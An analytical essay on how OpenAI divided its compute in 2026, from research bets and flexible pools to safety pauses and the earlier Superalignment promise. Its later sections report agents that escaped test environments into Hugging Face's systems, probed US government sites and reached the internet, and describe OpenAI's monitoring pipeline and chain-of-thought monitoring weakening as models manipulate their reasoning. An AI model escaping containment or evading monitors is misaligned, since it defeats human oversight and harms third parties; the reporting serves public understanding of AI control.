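By spring, OpenAI had shut down Sora's video generation. Altman and Greg Brockman, the company's president, discussed the decision in Core Memory's *The Great Reset At OpenAI*, and Brockman explained it at greater length to the journalist Alex Kantrowitz in *OpenAI President Greg Brockman*. He said the company's top two applications were a personal assistant and an AI that can solve hard problems for people, and that OpenAI wouldn't have enough compute even for those.

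Only a few months earlier, Altman had told staff to delay Pulse and several agents so they could concentrate on ChatGPT. The postponed work was now near the top of OpenAI's priorities. Fortune was right to call the delays temporary, but such quick changes must be hard on any project that needs years of steady support.

Brockman said that Sora was a different branch of technology from the GPT series and that it was very hard to pursue both. The models need separate development, and improving one may do little for the other. The GPT branch can handle text, speech and images with largely the same technology.

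This helps explain why the DALL-E team felt neglected even though Altman had made image generation a priority in the code red. Brockman said that OpenAI was still investing in image generation because the feature in ChatGPT uses the GPT architecture, unlike diffusion systems, which turn random noise into a picture step by step. An image team could therefore lose support if its work did not use the company's main technology, even while image generation remained a priority.

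Brockman also explained why promising results don't guarantee compute. In his experience, almost any mathematically sound idea in deep learning starts to give pretty good results if people put enough work into it. If so, showing that an idea works isn't enough to win GPUs for it, because many other ideas work too.

He defended concentration by comparing projects to vectors, which cancel out when they point in random directions and add up when they are aligned. The mathematics is right, since a hundred equal steps in random directions typically end about ten steps from the start, while a hundred in the same direction end a hundred steps away. This is a good argument when everyone is contributing to one model, but it works less well for a search, where failures don't cancel a success. If ten independent projects each have a 10 percent chance of finding an important new method, there is about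 a 65 percent chance that at least one will succeed. But each project needs enough compute for a fair test, and the former employees said researchers outside language models weren't getting that.

Kantrowitz asked whether OpenAI might miss something by doubling down on text models. Brockman answered, "absolutely, yes," and said that a company in this field has to make a bet. He was confident in this one and believed OpenAI had settled the debate over whether text models could lead to AGI. Sora was no longer a product, but Brockman said its research program would continue as work on robotics. He thought robotics would clearly become a transformative application but was still partly in the research phase. He didn't say how much compute the program would have.

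## Fewer bets, and compute moved to safety, June to December 2026

Brockman had defended concentrating on fewer bets across the company. On June 25, 2026, Chen told Latent Space how this works within research. In *OpenAI's Research Playbook*, he said the high-level roadmap should be stable because people need to see a path to what they are building. Within that roadmap, OpenAI was changing how it divided its compute.

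### Three to five bets from each group

The host asked how Chen decides which of the 300 regularly reviewed projects to back more heavily. Chen replied that OpenAI was focusing its bets and doing "a little bit more directive compute allocation". The research leaders choose a small number of bets from each group, "say three to five", tie them into the main roadmap and assign them large amounts of compute. Managers also get flexible pools of compute to use on whatever they believe in, and Chen said he doesn't like micromanaging them.

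That makes nine to fifteen big bets across the three research groups. Hundreds of smaller projects could still exist, but they would get their compute differently.

Suppose a group has 100 units of compute, with 80 assigned to four named bets and 20 to its manager's flexible pool. A researcher whose idea needs half a unit now has to convince only the manager. Under the process Chen described in December, the same idea needed a place in a central ranking. The manager probably understands the idea better than Chen or Pachocki could after a short discussion, and can decide without waiting for the next review. In theory, this is an improvement for small projects.

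How much the pools help depends on their size, and Chen gave no figures. He also did not reserve them for small projects. He said managers can use them to "fudge with the allocations that we prescribe", which presumably includes adding compute to a big bet that is running short. A manager who has to deliver four official bets has an obvious reason to use the pools that way.

A small project also depends more on one person's taste. Chen said the best managers recognize promising researchers partly by asking whether they themselves would be thinking about the researchers' ideas. He was talking about hiring and talent, but the same instinct probably affects who gets compute from a flexible pool, and it would favor ideas close to the manager's own. A project that belongs to no group, such as a new kind of network that changes both training and use, has no obvious pool to draw on.

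### How a small project becomes a bet, and what happens when one fails

The bottom-up parts of the core roadmap began as things that, in Chen's words, "no one was really trying to steer", but that one researcher believed in strongly. Flexible pools could supply compute for such a researcher's early experiments. But if each group has room for only three to five bets, a new bet will usually have to replace an old one, so its results must look better than those of a project that already has far more compute.

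Chen thinks good researchers differ from good engineers partly in their ability to convince others that their work is promising and then integrate it into the core roadmap. Relying on persuasion is reasonable when the evidence is incomplete, as it usually is, though it must be hard on people with good ideas who argue badly.

Some useful contributions need very little compute. Chen said that Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, lets one person quickly build a high-quality test of a model's abilities. Since OpenAI uses such tests to set targets, a researcher who builds a good one may be able to redirect a much larger team without asking for many GPUs.

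The host asked how OpenAI reviews a bet that has not worked out. Chen considers high-risk bets important and thinks failed ones still produce valuable write-ups. A good write-up would need to record how large the experiments were and which bugs the team had ruled out. OpenAI struggled with reinforcement learning for years before it could usefully apply the method to language models, so a careful account of a failure in 2026 could save a lot of work for anyone who tries again in 2028. Publishing a few of these accounts would also help outsiders compare the failures with reasoning, the success Chen prefers to talk about.

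### Why so few large bets

Chen expects few large new bets before models can do research by themselves, but he told Latent Space that OpenAI was still trying "some fairly significant ideas". When the host asked whether AGI needed two or three more breakthroughs, such as continual learning, he doubted that framing and said there were "clearly many shots on goal". Tworek would give continual learning much higher priority.

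Pachocki's September essay, *An Alien Mind*, traces the preference for few bets to about 2017, long before the code red. Several OpenAI projects at that time kept improving as they got more compute. The company then sought far more compute than it had planned to use and organized its research around a few very scalable directions. Pachocki now wants research focused on AI that improves AI, because he believes this is the only way to stay at the frontier.

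OpenAI published figures on its own use of AI agents the same day as the essay. Constantin (2026), in *An OpenAI slowdown, argued by the man running research*, reports that OpenAI's research organization was using 3.1 days of agent work for every day of human work. By mid-August the median researcher was using more than $600 worth of models a day at the prices OpenAI charges customers, and a researcher at the 90th percentile more than $7,000 worth.

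If the research organization still had about 500 people, those figures imply at least $470,000 a day, or about $170 million a year. That is roughly 0.3 percent of the $50 billion that OpenAI had committed to compute for 2026. By this minimum estimate, the agents are fairly cheap, but their experiments may not be. If an agent writes the code for ten experiments in an afternoon, its user still has to find the GPUs to run them. The figures measure how much work agents do and are weak evidence about whether they have good ideas.

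### The pauses

OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* describes how, in mid-2026, OpenAI agents undergoing cybersecurity tests escaped their test environment and entered the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company. Within weeks, safety had become a matter of how to allocate compute as well as a research problem.

OpenAI immediately stopped running its frontier models in research clusters on jobs that could execute code or use tools to reach the internet. It later paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, while it strengthened its research environments and monitoring. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold on August 18, when OpenAI published *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). OpenAI wrote in the post that it was also being cautious because Astra, an upcoming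 model, might have reached the "critical" level of hacking ability in the company's safety framework.

Smaller training runs, other research and work on customer products continued during the pause, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). Experts told Fortune that investigating the hack had probably used $4 million to $15 million worth of compute, a tiny amount for OpenAI. The delays to its research probably cost much more. Altman said the slowdown would affect "further-out releases", and Astra came out on September 3, so OpenAI seems to have protected its next product and delayed the model after it.

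Altman told the journalist Alex Heath that it was "a good time to slow down". Heath's *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (2026), published by TIME, describes a shift of resources toward safety. Altman said OpenAI had "shifted a lot of compute, not just to alignment research" but also to new monitoring systems, in a remark quoted by the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz. The Deep View reported that researchers moved too.

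The order in which work resumed is probably better evidence of OpenAI's priorities than Altman's "a lot". Many Astra jobs had to wait until OpenAI could move them to more secure environments, and OpenAI moved safety and alignment jobs first. During that period, an experiment could have enough GPUs and still be unable to run, so a manager's flexible pool wouldn't have helped a small project that needed to run Astra in one of those environments.

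On September 25, OpenAI disclosed that it was reviewing incidents from the summer in which agents searching federal government websites had acted unexpectedly. Hours later it halted training of its latest models, according to AsiaOne's *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (2026). KQED's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites* described it as the second pause in three months. OpenAI later said the pause lasted from September 20 to October 1, which would mean it began before the disclosure.

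### Five to ten percent of what?

Chen gave the most specific figure during the second pause, when he told MIT Technology Review that OpenAI had shifted 5 to 10 percent of its computing resources from training to safety work, including monitoring. The figure appears in Newsroom America's summary of the interview, *OpenAI Research Chief Defends Safety Record After Agent Hacks* (2026). He also said that OpenAI now monitored all its training runs, not only its deployed models.

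"Its computing resources" most naturally means all of OpenAI's compute, including what it uses to answer customers. But a research chief might easily mean the compute used for research and development, or only the part used for training. The difference is large. If OpenAI divided its $50 billion for 2026 in the proportions that Epoch AI estimated for 2024, the shift would be worth these amounts at an annual rate:

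| If the 5 to 10 percent is a share of | Estimated total for 2026 | Size of the shift |
|---|---|---|
| All compute | $50 billion | $2.5 billion to $5 billion |
| Research and development compute | $37 billion | $1.8 billion to $3.7 billion |
| Training compute | $22 billion | $1.1 billion to $2.2 billion |

The real proportions have probably changed since 2024, but even the smallest amount in the table is large. Chen described a change in safety's share and gave no total for safety work. An increase of five percentage points would be dramatic if safety had been getting 1 percent before, and much less so if it had been getting 15. The timing may have made the change easier, because a paused training run leaves GPUs free for other work.

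Part of the shift went to monitoring. In OpenAI's new system, small detectors examine a model's internal activity each time it produces a token (a word or piece of a word). They pass anything suspicious to larger automated investigators, which look at the model's reasoning and its use of tools. If these find a likely violation of a critical security boundary, the system alerts safety, security and research staff, who are supposed to pause the job unless they can establish within 30 minutes that it was a false alarm.

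OpenAI estimates that all this takes compute equal to roughly 20 percent of the inference compute it monitors. Reinforcement learning needs a great deal of inference, because the model has to produce many answers before training can reward the good ones. Heath (2026), in *Will Anthropic slow down?*, points out that the estimate is not 20 percent of all OpenAI's internal inference, though he still calls it a substantial compute tax.

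Monitoring alone could account for everything Chen described. Suppose the total he had in mind is 100 units. If 25 of them go to inference that OpenAI monitors, monitoring uses 5 units, and if 50 do, it uses 10. Altman said alignment research had also gained compute, so monitoring presumably didn't take all of it, but the published figures are compatible with alignment research getting very little.

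Designing a better monitor can be exploratory research, though running an existing one is not. Pachocki writes that OpenAI's main method, reading a model's chain of thought for signs of bad intentions, is becoming less reliable as models get better at manipulating their own reasoning and at thinking without writing anything down. Finding a replacement is a hard research problem. He also notes that progress on alignment has usually been tied to general progress in AI. Training models on human feedback, for example, made them better behaved and was key to the early AI assistants. OpenAI could reasonably count such work as safety, product research or both, so any percentage given for safety depends on how it classifies the work.

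Pachocki expects confidence in monitoring to increasingly limit the pace of AI progress. If he is right, the automated researcher may arrive later than Chen assumed in June, and human researchers will have longer to make new bets. That would weaken the case for concentrating on only a few bets.

### The promise of 2023

OpenAI had publicly promised compute for safety before. In July 2023 it set up the Superalignment team, led by Sutskever and Jan Leike, to find ways to control AI systems smarter than people. It promised the effort "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years". Less than a year later, both leaders had resigned and OpenAI had disbanded the team.

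About half a dozen people familiar with the team's work told Fortune that the team never received anything close to 20 percent. Kahn (2024), in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, reports that the team's regular compute budget, which OpenAI reassessed every quarter, was far smaller. The team could ask for extra "flex" compute between budgets, but OpenAI's leaders routinely refused. Leike wrote publicly that his team had sometimes been "struggling for compute". OpenAI didn't respond to Fortune's request for comment.

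The promise was badly defined. One of Kahn's sources said nobody had told the team whether it meant 20 percent every year, 5 percent a year for four years, or very little until the final year. The promise also covered only compute that OpenAI had secured by July 2023, which was a fixed amount, while the company's total compute was growing very fast. If OpenAI used 100 units in 2024 and gave the team 5, the team's share would be 5 percent. By 2026 the company would be using about 700 units, and the same 5 would be 0.7 percent.

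Chen's 5 to 10 percent is probably much more compute than OpenAI promised Superalignment in 2023, unless he meant a share of something very narrow. He was also describing a shift that had already happened. But Superalignment was supposed to do research on future systems, while part of the new compute is used to monitor current ones. An OpenAI employee who posts as roon joked "superalignment achieved" in response to the 20 percent monitoring estimate, which matches the 2023 figure but measures something different. Mowshowitz considered that premature.

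The Superalignment team's experience also shows why it matters who controls flexible compute. Several of Kahn's sources thought that, without Sutskever, the team had nobody with enough influence to argue for its share. Under the arrangement Chen described in June, the manager of a safety group could allocate compute to a modest experiment without asking senior executives, but a large one would still need their support.

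### Warnings and competition

The New York Times reported that employees had warned executives, including Brockman, months before the Hugging Face hack that OpenAI was not properly monitoring its models during training. OpenAI's August post supports part of this. In it, the company conceded that it had concentrated its monitoring on the work it considered riskiest and had not covered every training run in which models used tools. Monitoring them all would have used compute that researchers wanted for other things, although nobody has shown that this was why OpenAI did not do so.

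Critics had already made similar complaints about competition. Leike wrote in 2024 that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". In February 2026, a former employee quoted in *Senior staff departing OpenAI as firm prioritizes ChatGPT development* said that OpenAI had "less of a luxury to slow down" because Google and Anthropic could move ahead. Palazzolo and Efrati report in *OpenAI CEO Shifts Responsibilities, Preps ‘Spud’ AI Model* that Altman had also given up direct oversight of the safety and security teams to concentrate on raising capital, supply chains and building data centers. That doesn't prove the teams suffered, since another executive might have given them more attention.

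An OpenAI spokesperson replied that the company was still developing its security practices and recognized that it needed to move faster. The spokesperson said it had also slowed development and held back models that didn't meet its safety standards. Chen rejected the idea that OpenAI was on the defensive. According to Newsroom America's summary, he called the hacks accidents that happened on his watch and attributed the known cases, in May and June, to the same few models and the same flawed testing procedures, which OpenAI had since dropped. That explanation didn't cover another escape onto the public internet, which OpenAI reported on the day of the interview. It was the first since the company had taken preventive measures.

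Chen also said that OpenAI would not let itself fall far behind the frontier. He said it wanted to set a norm for the industry, and that its survival mattered because it cared deeply about alignment. He argued that the world had to prepare for openly available models as capable as the agents in the Hugging Face hack but deliberately misaligned. Pachocki likewise considers the need to build defenses the strongest argument for training smarter models quickly, but he adds that it must not become an excuse for recklessness.

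The argument has some force, since a company that falls far behind may have little influence over how others build AI. But it also means that the limit on how much OpenAI puts into safety depends on its competitors. Anthropic said in August that it wouldn't need to pause its most capable models if it followed its own safeguards, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). If rivals keep training, each further pause brings OpenAI closer to the point where Chen would want to stop slowing down.

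Self-interest could also push OpenAI toward more safety work. Joshua Saxe, whom Mowshowitz quotes, saw the pause as a rational business decision, because nobody wants to train models that keep breaking out and creating legal liability. Mowshowitz agreed that underinvestment in alignment was now hurting profits, but doubted that companies that react only after such failures would be careful enough.

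### The position in November

By November, OpenAI had turned some of its emergency measures into standing rules. Its *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on November 18, sets out safeguards for research, use by staff and public release. Frontier training now runs without internet access. The Japanese news site 日本時事新聞 reports in *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表* (2026) that a job stops automatically if monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet anyway, and that a separate system can halt a research job's output within 35 seconds of an order.

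OpenAI also wants researchers to justify a large run before they continue it. In September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that any frontier reinforcement learning run should require structured safety documentation. OpenAI described matching the rigor of safety cases in other dangerous industries as an aspiration. Even a less rigorous requirement would change how OpenAI allocates compute, because the project at the top of Chen's list could have GPUs but lack permission to use them.

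OpenAI is still pursuing more capable models. On November 30, in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, Altman and Brockman called it "imperative to continue building smarter AI", though they also called for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people.
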